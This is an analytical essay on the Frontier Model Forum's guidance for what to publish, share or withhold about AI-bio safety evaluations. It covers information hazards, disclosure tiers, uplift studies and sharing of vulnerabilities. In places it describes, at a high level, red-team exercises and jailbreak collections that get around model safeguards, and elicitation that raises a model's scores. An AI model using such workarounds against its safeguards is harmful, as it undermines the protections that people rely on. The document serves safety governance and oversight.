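# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on reporting AI-bio evaluation results

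## Why is it hard to decide what to publish about biological tests of AI?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) come from those six firms. Members' fees pay for its work, according to its *Our mission* page. The Forum publishes briefs on good practice, which are not binding, even on its members.

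The Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March 2025. This reporting brief covers AI-bio safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model has biological knowledge or skills that could help someone cause large-scale harm. Anyone who runs such a test has to decide what to publish about it. The Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure, in which some details go to the public, some go to a trusted network of selected recipients such as government agencies and vetted researchers, and some stay private.

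Deciding what to publish is hard because the details that let outsiders check a test are often the same ones that could help someone misuse a model.

### What the tests produce

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to testing their models for dangerous biological abilities. These frameworks usually rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The tests provide evidence on whether a model has reached that threshold.

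The reporting brief covers three kinds of test, which the Frontier Model Forum had defined in a taxonomy three months earlier. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, so anyone who has the set can repeat the test and compare models. A harmless example of a question is "Which part of a plant cell captures light?"

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker. They talk to the model and adjust their approach to its responses, which makes the exercise good at finding weaknesses that nobody had thought to write a question about. In a harmless version, organizers could instruct a model to refuse every question about baking bread, then give testers an afternoon to persuade it to give a recipe.

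An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources such as internet search, set both the same task, and compare the results. The task could be to plan a school experiment on how light affects bean seedlings. If graders gave the AI group's plans an average of 70 points and the search group's 60, the uplift would be 10 points. The 70 alone would be very little evidence of the model's effect, since beginners with a search engine would score 60 without it.

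Each method produces something awkward to publish. A benchmark includes a list of questions that someone judged relevant to danger. A successful red-team exercise may produce a working way around a model's safeguards, and an uplift study may show where in a task a model's help matters most. Testers also run many of these evaluations before the developer has added safeguards, to see everything the model can do, so the results may describe a more dangerous system than the one the public gets.

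Most of what the public sees about biological tests of AI appears in model reports, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results (many developers call them system cards or model cards). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed. Each still contained useful details that the other two lacked.

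### The case for openness

The Forum's reporting brief gives two main reasons to publish. Fuller reporting can raise public trust in a test's results. It also lets other researchers repeat the study, compare it with others and work out which methods are good, all of which are badly needed in a young field of measurement.

The argument about trust is stronger than the Forum's short statement of it suggests. A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. Suppose its report says only that the model remained below the capability threshold. A biologist reading it cannot tell whether the questions were hard, whether the graders knew the subject, or whether the testers seriously tried to bring out the model's full ability. A weakness in any of these could make a dangerous model look safe. If the report described the methods, the biologist could use her expertise to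 challenge them instead of having to decide whether to believe the developer.

Replication runs into the same wall. Two laboratories may both report 60% on tests of "biological troubleshooting" and have measured quite different things.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The case for restraint draws on two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which can also do harm, to focus on cases where the information is true and the world would be safer if fewer people had it.

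He then classified the hazard by what is shared. Specific data can be dangerous, and he gives the example of a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. A general idea can be dangerous even without data. Once people knew that a fission bomb was possible, for example, a capable team could work out much of the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already in the open literature.

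Bostrom's explanation is that an adversary has to search for a good way to do harm among countless poor ones. This takes time, and publicity shortens the search. A burglar could find the three houses with broken locks on a street of a thousand by trying every door, but a newspaper article naming them would save him the walk. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders concentrate on the worst weaknesses, the more useful their findings become to an enemy.

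Strictly, an attention hazard is one kind of information hazard, but the Forum's pairing of "information and attention hazards" is useful because the two call for different remedies. An editor can remove a dangerous technical detail and publish the rest, but removing details does much less against an attention hazard. Suppose a model report states that a model did far better than expected at one obscure stage of laboratory work. Even if the report gives no instructions, a reader with bad intentions learns which model to ask and what to ask it about. The hazard remains even if the underlying facts are in any university library, because it comes from drawing attention to them.

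The Forum raises this worry in its reporting brief, where it writes that reports on these tests "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". The worry also applies to the testing tools. The AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the Forum now manages, paid for a set of about 1,000 test prompts on biological threats. When the Forum published its annual report in December 2025, the dataset and the research papers about it were still waiting for an information-hazard review. The Forum also promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page to publish material there only after careful review by experts in the field.

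Withholding information can also be dangerous. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. A conspicuous gap in an otherwise full model report could have the same effect. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms from information are, or how they compare with its benefits, so his terms help name a risk but don't help decide when it is worth taking.

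Developers can also have a good scientific reason, unrelated to misuse, to keep a test private. Public questions tend to end up in the data developers use to train later models, and a model that has already seen the answers will score well whatever its real ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) therefore recommends protecting test sets and regularly renewing the questions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer is keeping a test private for this reason or another.

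### The precautionary rule

The Forum resolves the conflict with a rule it calls "fundamentally precautionary". Under the reporting brief, information should be shared with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will not lead to information or attention hazards.

A person who weighs risks against benefits shares a detail when the benefit of sharing it is greater than the chance that it helps someone do harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. Under the precautionary rule, read literally, the benefit doesn't count, and the detail is withheld until people are confident that the chance of misuse is close to zero. Two details with the same small chance of misuse are therefore treated the same, even if one would spare other laboratories a year of mistakes and the other would help them very little.

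The rule also moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to publish. Bostrom began his paper by noting a common presumption in favour of knowledge, and most of science follows it. Researchers publish their methods, and anyone who wants to withhold something has to explain why. Under the Forum's rule, the person who wants to publish has to show that no harm will follow. An expert can sometimes show this for a technical detail, but it is close to impossible for an attention hazard, because nobody can survey the people who might take notice.

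Applied strictly, the rule would leave almost nothing public, but the Forum does not apply it strictly. It describes the public tier as information that poses "minimal" hazards, rather than none. It wants reports to name a tested model that is already publicly released so that outside security experts can work on the problem, though it concedes that naming the model may increase the hazard. It also justifies the private tier by saying that the risks of sharing would outweigh the benefits, so *B* still counts. The rule is better understood as a strong default towards caution, with exceptions that the Forum made by weighing risks against benefits.

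A good argument for such a default is that a developer can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back a published one. When the possible harm is very large, this justifies some delay, even if the delay hinders research.

But the rule covers only the harm that circulating information might do. Withholding it can also create a biological risk. If a test has a flaw, and nobody outside the company can see enough of the test to find it, the company may release a model that it wrongly believes to be safe. The Forum also doesn't specify what counts as high confidence or who decides whether anyone has it. In practice the decision will usually fall to whoever ran the test, which is often the developer, and the developer has commercial reasons not to publish. The caution may well be sincere, but precaution and self-interest will often lead to the same decision, so a reader who finds a gap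 in a model report cannot tell which of them caused it.

The objection is strongest against secrecy about how a test was done. Details such as the number of participants, their training and the comparison group are very useful to a critic but of little use to an attacker, and the Forum is fairly open about them. The rule is much easier to defend for the content of the tests, such as a question that spells out something hazardous.

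### Where the brief came from, and where it stands

Before publishing its own norms, the Frontier Model Forum suggested that government institutes could help set them. In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for information on the safety of AI models in chemistry and biology. The last answer in the Forum's response, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (3 December 2024), covers what national AI safety institutes could do to create and spread good practice. The Forum wrote that the institutes combined technical expertise with broad relationships and were "well placed to help set norms" for balancing transparency against information and attention hazards.

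Three and a half months later, the Forum published the reporting brief. The two steps are compatible, since "help set" allows others to contribute. Still, the norms came from an association of the firms whose models are being tested.

The Frontier Model Forum says that bi-monthly meetings of a working group with biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms helped inform this brief and two others. The brief refers both to "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms" and to an emerging expert consensus. These are different things, and the Forum does not name the experts or report how far each of them agreed. It calls its recommendations "general rather than absolute" and acknowledges in a footnote that people may still disagree about which category a given kind of information belongs in. The brief is useful, but readers should probably treat it as the considered position of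 six companies after expert advice, not as a consensus across the field.

The Forum promised to review the guidelines regularly and said they might change as research on the hazards continued or models became more capable. On 10 September 2026, almost eighteen months after the brief came out, the Forum's *Publications* list still showed it under its original date, with no later version. In the meantime, the Forum had published other biology briefs, on biosafety thresholds in May 2025, measures against misuse in July 2025, and AI agents and biological tools in July 2026.

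In its multilingual brief, also from July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still links to the 2025 reporting brief. It lists standard disclosure norms among the work yet to be done, and asks that these norms make methods and overall results visible while keeping sensitive test items private.

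## What does the guidance say to publish, share or withhold?

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information from an AI-bio safety evaluation into its three tiers. Eleven go to the public, four go to trusted networks and three stay private. The table below follows the Forum's order. An asterisk marks an item that may change tier depending on the test's result.

| Item | Tier | What the Forum asks for | Reason it gives |
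|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | 1, public | State clearly what the testers wanted to find out | Researchers can understand the scope without sensitive details |
| Scientific domain | 1, public | Name the general field and, if suitable, the sub-field | Gives context for the results |
| High-level evaluation methods | 1, public | Name the type of test and describe its content broadly | Experts can assess the results, and the public can trust them more |
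| Public benchmark evaluation methods | 1, public | Report in full | No separate reason |
| Participant profile | 1, public | Describe the participants, including their expertise in biology and experience with the model | Readers can judge validity and look for bias |
| Models tested* | 1, public | Name the models, without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones | Others can interpret, repeat or extend the test |
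| Task examples* | 1, public | Show sample tasks that create no information hazard, and explain that they are low-risk | Builds trust, makes results tangible and helps other testers |
| Analysis methodology* | 1, public | Explain how the testers calculated their figures | Scientists can check the results and build on them |
| Key high-level findings* | 1, public | Summarize results from public and private tests | Builds trust in safety claims |
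| Public benchmark results | 1, public | Report in full | No separate reason |
| Study limitations | 1, public | Acknowledge weaknesses in the methods and findings | Prevents misreading and helps improve later tests |
| Fully specified threat models* | 2, trusted networks | Share the full account of who might cause harm and how, but keep the gravest cases mostly private | Experts can discuss details while limiting their spread |
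| In-depth evaluation methods | 2, trusted networks | Share the detailed research design, especially of new techniques | Some material is too sensitive or proprietary to publish |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation of results* | 2, trusted networks | Share what the results imply for risk and for safety research | Experts can give feedback, while hazardous results stay out of public view |
| Model enhancements* | 2, trusted networks | Share how testers increased the model's abilities, for example by fine-tuning it | Others can interpret and reproduce the results, but publicity could help misusers |
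| Specific model vulnerabilities* | 3, private | Tell only those who need the information for a decision | Attackers could exploit the weakness |
| Training data | 3, private | Withhold the data that made a model better at a biology benchmark | Misuse, attention hazards and proprietary concerns |
| Private datasets | 3, private | Share only with developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them for a decision | None beyond the tier's general reason, that the risks outweigh the benefits |

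The Forum says that reports "may include" the items on its public list, but it uses "should" in most of the entries. The brief is not binding, so this difference has little practical effect, but it makes it harder to tell whether a report that omits an item has departed from the guidance.

### What the public should see

The Frontier Model Forum wants the report to include one example question from every benchmark, with any hazardous part redacted. A harmless version might read: "A student grows [redacted] seedlings beside a window and they all lean to one side. What should she change?" From this, a reader can tell that the benchmark tests troubleshooting and not just memory, and can roughly guess its difficulty. But if the benchmark has 200 questions, the reader hasn't seen the other 199, and the developer chose which one to show. The redaction may also have removed whatever made the question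 hard.

Apart from that one question, the amount of detail depends on whether the benchmark is public. If it is, the Forum wants developers to publish their methods and results in full. If the benchmark is private, it wants them to publish a broad description of the method and a high-level finding, such as the model's accuracy. This distinction makes sense on safety grounds, because anyone with access to the model can run a public benchmark and get the results anyway.

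Under this guidance, the fullest reporting often applies to the least decisive tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report the Forum released five weeks after the reporting brief, says developers can finish automated benchmark comparisons within days. These comparisons are often sufficient for models well behind the frontier. As a model gets closer to a capability threshold, developers turn to narrower tests designed with specialists, and sometimes to simulations of a whole threat scenario. If a developer builds those tests itself and keeps them private, outsiders will know the least about models near a threshold, which give them the most reason to worry.

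The public findings should also include a general risk level, such as medium, high or critical, both before and after the developer adds safeguards. Both ratings are useful because a "medium" rating after safeguards could, on its own, mean either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it has the ability but usually refuses to use it. In the second case, the public's safety depends on the refusals holding up against someone determined to get past them.

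For tests with human participants, the Frontier Model Forum asks for "the human baseline or participant performance", because readers need the context and sharing it probably wouldn't increase the risk. The "or" is a weakness, because a report on the seedling study described earlier could arguably satisfy this wording by giving the AI group's 70 points and leaving out the search group's 60. The guidance should ask for both in uplift studies.

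The last public item, study limitations, covers doubts about whether the results generalize, biases in the data and low statistical power. It also covers what the Forum calls "benchmark load", meaning whether a benchmark consists of one question or a series.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose AI help raises scores in the seedling study by 10 points, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20. With ten people per group and the usual 5% significance test, the study would have slightly less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect. For a four-in-five chance, it would need about 64 people per group. An underpowered safety test can make it look as though a model gives no help when it does, so a report of "no significant uplift" means little unless readers know how large an effect the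 study could have detected.

### The stricter rule for uplift studies

Under the guidance, the public would learn much less about the methods of uplift studies than about those of public benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum writes that most publicly available evaluations benefit from open discussion of their methods, but that others, "such as uplift studies", should remain among trusted networks or stay private.

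The public tier includes the fact that the test was a controlled trial, the participants' backgrounds and performance, how the testers calculated the results, and the main limitations. The in-depth design stays restricted. That presumably includes the full instructions to participants and the detailed grading scheme, although the Forum doesn't say where a high-level description ends and an in-depth one begins. The Forum also doesn't mention the number of participants, but a careful report would have to give it, because nobody can check a claim about statistical power without it.

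The restriction is defensible. A realistic uplift study has to break a dangerous project into tasks that participants can attempt, so its instructions could outline the project. Even a grading scheme could reveal which steps matter most.

Readers need to know the design of an uplift study more than that of most other tests. In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulations, which are often run as comparative uplift studies, "the most direct measure for risk widely available". It also warns that a negative result may come from the experiment's design rather than a real limit on the model. A slightly different scenario or a larger sample might have shown a danger that the study missed. A study can also overstate the danger, because the organizers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker might struggle to get.

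If testers report only that a model gave little help, readers can't tell whether the model is weak, the tasks were badly chosen or the participants had too little time. Most of the information that would distinguish these explanations isn't dangerous. Testers could publish the time limit, the training participants received and how graders resolved disagreements, while withholding the tasks. The Forum would have done better to judge each part of an uplift study by how hazardous it is than to restrict the in-depth methods as a whole, particularly as some studies use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

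### Who may receive the rest

The Frontier Model Forum lists five kinds of recipient in a trusted network:

- relevant government agencies
- trusted members of the research community
- other AI developers
- key vendors
- third-party facilitators

The guidance gives no criteria for deciding which researchers are trusted or which vendors are "key". The choice seems to belong to whoever holds the information. A well-connected biosecurity expert could therefore see the detailed methods while an equally qualified critic whom no developer knows could not.

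The private tier is for people responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or, when appropriate, government agencies. The Forum also allows a specific vulnerability to be shared with the evaluator, national security groups and the deployer, the organization that makes the model available to users. Private datasets may go to developers, evaluators and national security bodies. The Forum names no recipients for training data and warns against even "semi-public" sharing of it.

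Governments and developers appear in both tiers, so a recipient's type doesn't determine what it may see. In the private tier, that depends on whether the recipient needs the information for a decision. A government agency that studies biological risk could receive a detailed threat model to discuss with other experts, but it should receive the details of an AI model's vulnerability only if it has to address it.

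Private datasets don't fit neatly into this scheme. The Forum defines the private tier as information that should not circulate "even among trusted networks", but in footnote 10 it says there may be value in sharing private datasets with those networks, and names itself as an example of one. Evaluators could use the shared datasets to assess other models. The Forum also says that the in-depth methods, which are in the trusted-network tier, may include bespoke benchmarks and datasets with hazardous knowledge. A developer could therefore cite the brief to justify either sharing a private benchmark with a trusted network or withholding it. The most sensible reading is probably that datasets stay private by default and their owners may make exceptions.

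The Frontier Model Forum has since built a channel that could be used to share private tests with competitors. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an arrangement that protects intellectual property, complies with antitrust law and covers dangerous biological capabilities, among other subjects. Recipients may use what they learn to inform evaluations, but only to identify and reduce safety and security risks. These terms make sharing a test less commercially risky. So far, however, the Forum has piloted the channel only among its six member firms, so footnote 10 is currently much more useful to them than to an independent evaluator.

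### Danger and commercial confidentiality

The precautionary rule concerns only danger, so it doesn't justify withholding information to protect a company's investment. However, the Frontier Model Forum also gives commercial reasons for restricting some items, using the word "proprietary" for material in the in-depth methods, training data and private datasets. For the other four restricted items, it gives only safety reasons.

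The three items with a commercial element are the only restricted items without an asterisk, which means the Forum doesn't expect a test's result to change who may see them. One would expect this of commercial secrets, because a set of questions costs the same to write whether the model scores 20% or 90%. But it doesn't prove that commercial motives decided the matter, because a question that spells out something hazardous is also just as dangerous whatever the score.

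Readers usually can't tell which reason applied to a particular omission, and the Forum doesn't ask developers to explain omissions or even list them. A model report can still contain clues. If it describes an unreleased set of questions as harmless stand-ins, for example, danger is a less convincing reason for withholding them.

Explaining why material is withheld isn't difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* does so for test prompts still awaiting an information-hazard review. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a similar explanation for documents it covers. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers who redact public disclosures must describe the character of the redactions and justify them, whether the reason is a trade secret or public safety.

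Labeling a single paragraph "withheld because it is dangerous" could itself create an attention hazard. But a developer could give its reasons for withholding a whole category. It could say, for example, that it keeps all its biology questions private so that they stay out of training data, and that a minority also contain hazardous details. This would let critics question its reasons without pointing anyone to a particular weakness.

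The best argument for keeping proprietary tests private is that published questions can enter training data, and a contaminated test can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an older one that they already consider safe. If contamination inflates the older model's score, that model appears more dangerous than it is, and a dangerous new model can look safe by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking that test questions haven't entered the training data among the good practices for comparing models.

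Suppose an older model already on the market scored 70% on a test, but would have scored 50% if it hadn't seen many of the questions in training. A new model that hasn't seen them scores 65%. The new model looks weaker although it is considerably more capable, so the developer may decide that no further testing is necessary. Public questions also make it easier to train a model, intentionally or not, to refuse those exact questions while still answering similar ones.

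Cost is also a reason to withhold test questions. Writing narrow tests of dangerous abilities takes a lot of specialist expertise, and a company may be less willing to pay for it if every rival gets the questions free once they're published. This reason is commercial, but withholding the questions also benefits safety if the company wouldn't otherwise have built the test.

These arguments justify protecting the questions and answers, but not withholding the number of questions, who wrote them, how graders marked the answers or how well human experts did, because no model could raise its score by memorizing that information. They also don't rule out letting an outside evaluator inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. If a report omits all of this and the only reason given is that the benchmark is proprietary, it withholds far more than these arguments justify.

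### What an assessment report may contain

The reporting brief is mainly about who gets which information. In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says more about the reasoning that should support a result, in its discussion of "bottleneck assessments". These test whether a model has an ability whose absence experts consider a current barrier to severe harm. For example, if most beginners failed at baking bread because they couldn't judge when the dough was ready, a bottleneck assessment would test whether the model could help them with that.

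Developers typically write up the analysis in reports. The Forum says these may explain how the testers chose the threshold for concern, for example from human experts' performance or an analysis of threat scenarios. They may also explain why a given score does or does not mean that the bottleneck is gone, and how the model's performance relates to real-world risk.

The testers also analyse the limits of their work, including whether they may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, left gaps in the method or missed unusual cases. They may report error margins with the results. Some try to estimate how the model's abilities could grow with better techniques, though the Forum advises treating such projections with caution.

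The margin of error can change the conclusion drawn from a score. Suppose a developer decides that a score of 65% would be concerning, and the model gets 60% on a test of 50 questions. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the result doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. With 500 questions, the margin falls to about four points, and the same score would be fairly good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

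The April report does not say who should read the contents it describes, which would suit an internal memo, a briefing for a government agency or a public model report. Under the reporting brief, the limitations would go to the public, and the error margins probably would too, as part of the analysis methodology. The Frontier Model Forum puts the reasoning that connects a score to a level of risk, which it calls "risk interpretation of evaluation results", in the trusted-network tier and allows only some of the detail to appear publicly at a high level. A biologist outside the network could learn that a model scored 60% and that its developer rated the risk as medium, without seeing the argument that connects the two.

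## When does a test result change who is told, and how are they told?

The Frontier Model Forum puts an asterisk beside eight of its 18 items because their tier may depend on the test results. Four of the eight normally go to the public: the models tested, task examples, the analysis methodology and the key high-level findings. A worrying result can move any of these into a more restricted tier. For example, details of the analysis that point to an ability that could be misused should go only to trusted networks.

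Three more items start in the trusted-network tier and can become either more public or more private. If the hazards allow it, testers may publish, at a high level, some of their detailed interpretation and some of their elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's full ability. Full threat models for the gravest dangers should stay mostly private. The eighth item, specific model vulnerabilities, starts out private and can only become more open.

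Two footnotes extend the same treatment to items without an asterisk. Testers may withhold the biological sub-domain, or describe the participants only in general terms, if the results make those details risky. Reporting that complete beginners succeeded with a model's help, for instance, reveals how little training the task now requires, but critics need the same fact to judge what the result means.

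### How long a vulnerability stays secret

The Forum's example of a vulnerability is "a propensity to output hazardous information". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a model that answers dangerous questions when asked directly and one that answers them only after an elaborate trick.

When a test finds an exploitable weakness in a model, the Frontier Model Forum's rule is that only people who need the details to make a decision should receive them until the developer has fixed the weakness or a preset time, such as 12 months, has passed. Testers may tell trusted networks sooner that a model is exploitable, as long as they don't reveal which model it is or how to exploit it.

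Software security researchers have long used deadlines like this to push companies to fix flaws before they become public. The Forum's version applies much less pressure, because after 12 months testers "may" share the details more widely but don't have to, and "more widely" need not mean publicly. The Forum also doesn't say when the 12 months begin. Its entry on analysis methodology has no time limit, and says that findings pointing to an exploitable vulnerability should stay out of public view until someone fixes it. A developer that never fixed the problem could cite that entry to keep the findings secret indefinitely.

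The time limit also works badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have. If testers published the method after a year, attackers could use it on those copies. It would be safer to announce that the weakness exists and keep the method private for longer.

### When a developer says the model can't do it

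An inability claim is a claim that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks a dangerous capability. It can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers who make such a claim to be more open about every category of information. These experts argue that the details are less dangerous if testers have looked for the capability and not found it, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim.

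If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level.

The experts are right that claims that a model can't do something need more checking. A model's failures are weak evidence unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 30 independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be almost 10%, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 straight failures. The number of attempts is harmless information, and nobody outside the company can judge the claim without it.

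The argument that the details are less dangerous is weaker, because it depends on the testers' conclusion being correct, which outsiders are supposed to check. If the testers missed an ability, the details they publish describe a capable model. Hazardous test questions are also hazardous regardless of the model's score. The extra openness should therefore cover the testers' methods, including the number of attempts and the time spent, more than the content of the tests.

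After a model crosses a threshold, the public has less reason to doubt the test result, since developers rarely gain from exaggerating the danger of their own products. But the model's safety now depends on its safeguards, so outsiders need to check whether those work, and an overall risk level barely helps them do that.

### The same benchmark with two different scores

Suppose a developer has a private benchmark of 200 questions about why seedling experiments fail, and treats this harmless subject as sensitive. Twelve plant biologists answer 60% of the questions correctly on average, and the developer uses that average as its threshold. One model scores 35%, and its successor scores 82% on the same questions a year later.

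The table gives one reasonable reading of what the developer would publish each time under the Forum's guidance.

| Line of the public report | After a score of 35% | After a score of 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can the model work out why biological experiments fail? | Unchanged |
| Scientific domain | Plant biology, specifically seedling growth | Plant biology |
| Method | Private benchmark of 200 troubleshooting questions | Unchanged |
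| Participant profile | Twelve plant biologists, with details of their training | Experts in biology |
| Model tested | Named | Possibly unnamed if not yet released |
| Example question | One question, with any hazardous detail removed | A question that reveals less about the model's strengths |
| Analysis methodology | How graders marked the answers, with an analysis for each type of problem | How graders marked the answers |
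| Key findings | 35%, against 60% for experts, and a low risk level | A high risk level before safeguards and the level after them, possibly without the score |
| Limitations | The main weaknesses of the test | Unchanged |

A developer can hardly withhold the model's name from a model report, so that line matters mainly in studies that compare several models.

The questions are the same both times, so their content can't explain the changes. The second report is shorter because a reader would learn from the result that this model is worth asking for help with this kind of problem.

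If a developer reports the risk level without the score, readers can't tell whether the model clearly beat the experts or did about as well as they did. With 200 questions, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the model clearly beat the experts' average of 60%. If it had scored 62%, the margin would be about seven points, and it might be no better than the experts. A developer could describe both results as "high risk". The overall score gives an attacker little information beyond the risk level, so the developer should usually publish it. The breakdown by type of problem is much more useful to an attacker and is a better candidate for withholding.

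### What readers can infer from silence

If developers omit details mainly after worrying results, an omission suggests a worrying result. Suppose 20 out of 100 reports contain a worrying result, and developers omit the sub-domain from 16 of those 20 and, for unrelated reasons, from four of the other 80. Then 16 of the 20 reports without a sub-domain have a worrying result. Any reader who notices the omission, including an attacker, can therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a worrying result from 20% to 80%.

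Developers would mostly answer this objection by publishing the risk level anyway. If a report already lists the risk as high, the missing sub-domain reveals little more about how dangerous the model is, and the ability that caused the concern stays secret. But the Frontier Model Forum gives the risk level only as an example of what researchers may share after a model crosses a threshold, and doesn't ask for it every time.

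Leaving out a detail can still reveal too much when a report covers several tests. If the developer names the sub-domain for four tests and omits it for the fifth, readers can see which test caused the concern and may guess its subject by elimination. The developer could avoid this by deciding before the tests how much detail to publish, and keeping to that decision whatever the scores. This would work well for sub-domains, because readers lose fairly little without them, but badly for methods, because it would also hide the details outsiders need to check a claim that a model can't do something.

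### Naming a model that people already use

When testers find a serious biological vulnerability in a chatbot that is already on the market, the Frontier Model Forum gives them conflicting advice about whether to name the chatbot.

In its entry on models tested, the Forum favours naming a model that has a vulnerability and is already in public use, so that outside security experts can help. But it later says that reports should not name a model among those tested if it has an exploitable vulnerability that may significantly increase biological risk. The Forum makes no exception there for models already in public use.

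The testers could list the chatbot among several models without saying which one had the problem. This would follow the Forum's advice not to draw "undue attention" to especially vulnerable models, but it wouldn't tell outside experts where to look, which is the reason for naming the chatbot.

It would be better to tell the developer first, give it a short time to fix the weakness, and then name the model. Attackers can already use the chatbot, so withholding its name for a long time protects the public less than it would for an unreleased model, and businesses that have built products on it need to know about the weakness. The Forum sets out a similar sequence for disclosing the details of a vulnerability, but not for naming the model.

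### The dispute over elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts disagree about how much to publish on elicitation techniques, which it calls "model enhancements". These include fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Publishing these techniques would help both other researchers and attackers.

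According to footnote 8, many experts want elicitation methods to be public, but there wasn't enough consensus to put them in the public tier. This follows the precautionary rule, which puts the burden of proof on those who favor publication.

The footnote allows testers to publicly report roughly how much effort they put in, such as the number of hours, and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. Further detail should go to trusted networks or stay private. The Forum's summary table lists "High-Level Model Enhancements" in the trusted-network tier, although the footnote allows high-level information to be public.

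Readers need this information because elicitation can determine whether a model scores above or below a threshold. Suppose a model scores 40% on the seedling benchmark as released, 55% with a search tool and 70% after fine-tuning. If the threshold is 60%, a developer that ran only the first test could claim that the model lacks the ability, even though anyone able to fine-tune it could raise its score above the threshold.

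Hours alone are a poor measure of effort, because a specialist may achieve more in ten hours than a beginner in 100. A useful public report would also include details that don't teach readers how to cause harm: whether the testers fine-tuned the model, whether they first removed its tendency to refuse, and how many attempts they allowed per question.

The Forum could also have used its asterisk more here. A technique that raised a dangerous ability above the threshold is worth hiding. Publishing one that barely helped gives attackers much less, and the failed attempt is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Elicitation methods should therefore be shared more openly when the model stays well below the threshold.

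### How restricted results travel

To share restricted results, developers need a channel that their lawyers will accept. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* appeared on 28 March 2025, ten days after the reporting brief. All the member firms had signed a voluntary agreement, which covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
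- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, including abilities that could contribute to biological threats

A worrying score on a biological test would fall under "capabilities of concern". A threat model for biological misuse probably would too, since the "threats" category covers attacks on the AI models themselves. A reassuring result is harder to place. The reporting brief puts in-depth methods in the trusted-network tier so that experts can improve them, but the methods of a test that found nothing alarming don't clearly belong to any of the three categories.

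In its May 2026 account of the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including informing evaluations, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents, doing safety research and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A company that learns how a rival's model acquired a biological ability may not use the information to build a more capable product. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read, and the Forum doesn't describe any way to check compliance.

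In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, described the agreement in a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. It added that "details on implementation and use are unclear".

The Forum has since answered part of that criticism. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance for prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

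These accounts show that members use the channel, but not how often they share anything, how much of it concerns biology, or what any company changed as a result. The Forum could publish yearly counts for each category with little hazard. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a biological result in the trusted-network tier usually reaches the other five firms.

Sharing with governments is less developed. The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to create channels between companies and governments since its launch in July 2023, but in May 2026 it still described "appropriate information sharing with government partners" as something it was working to explore.

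The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on government access to new models. Officials were to design a voluntary framework for early access and a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The committee's account doesn't mention biology.

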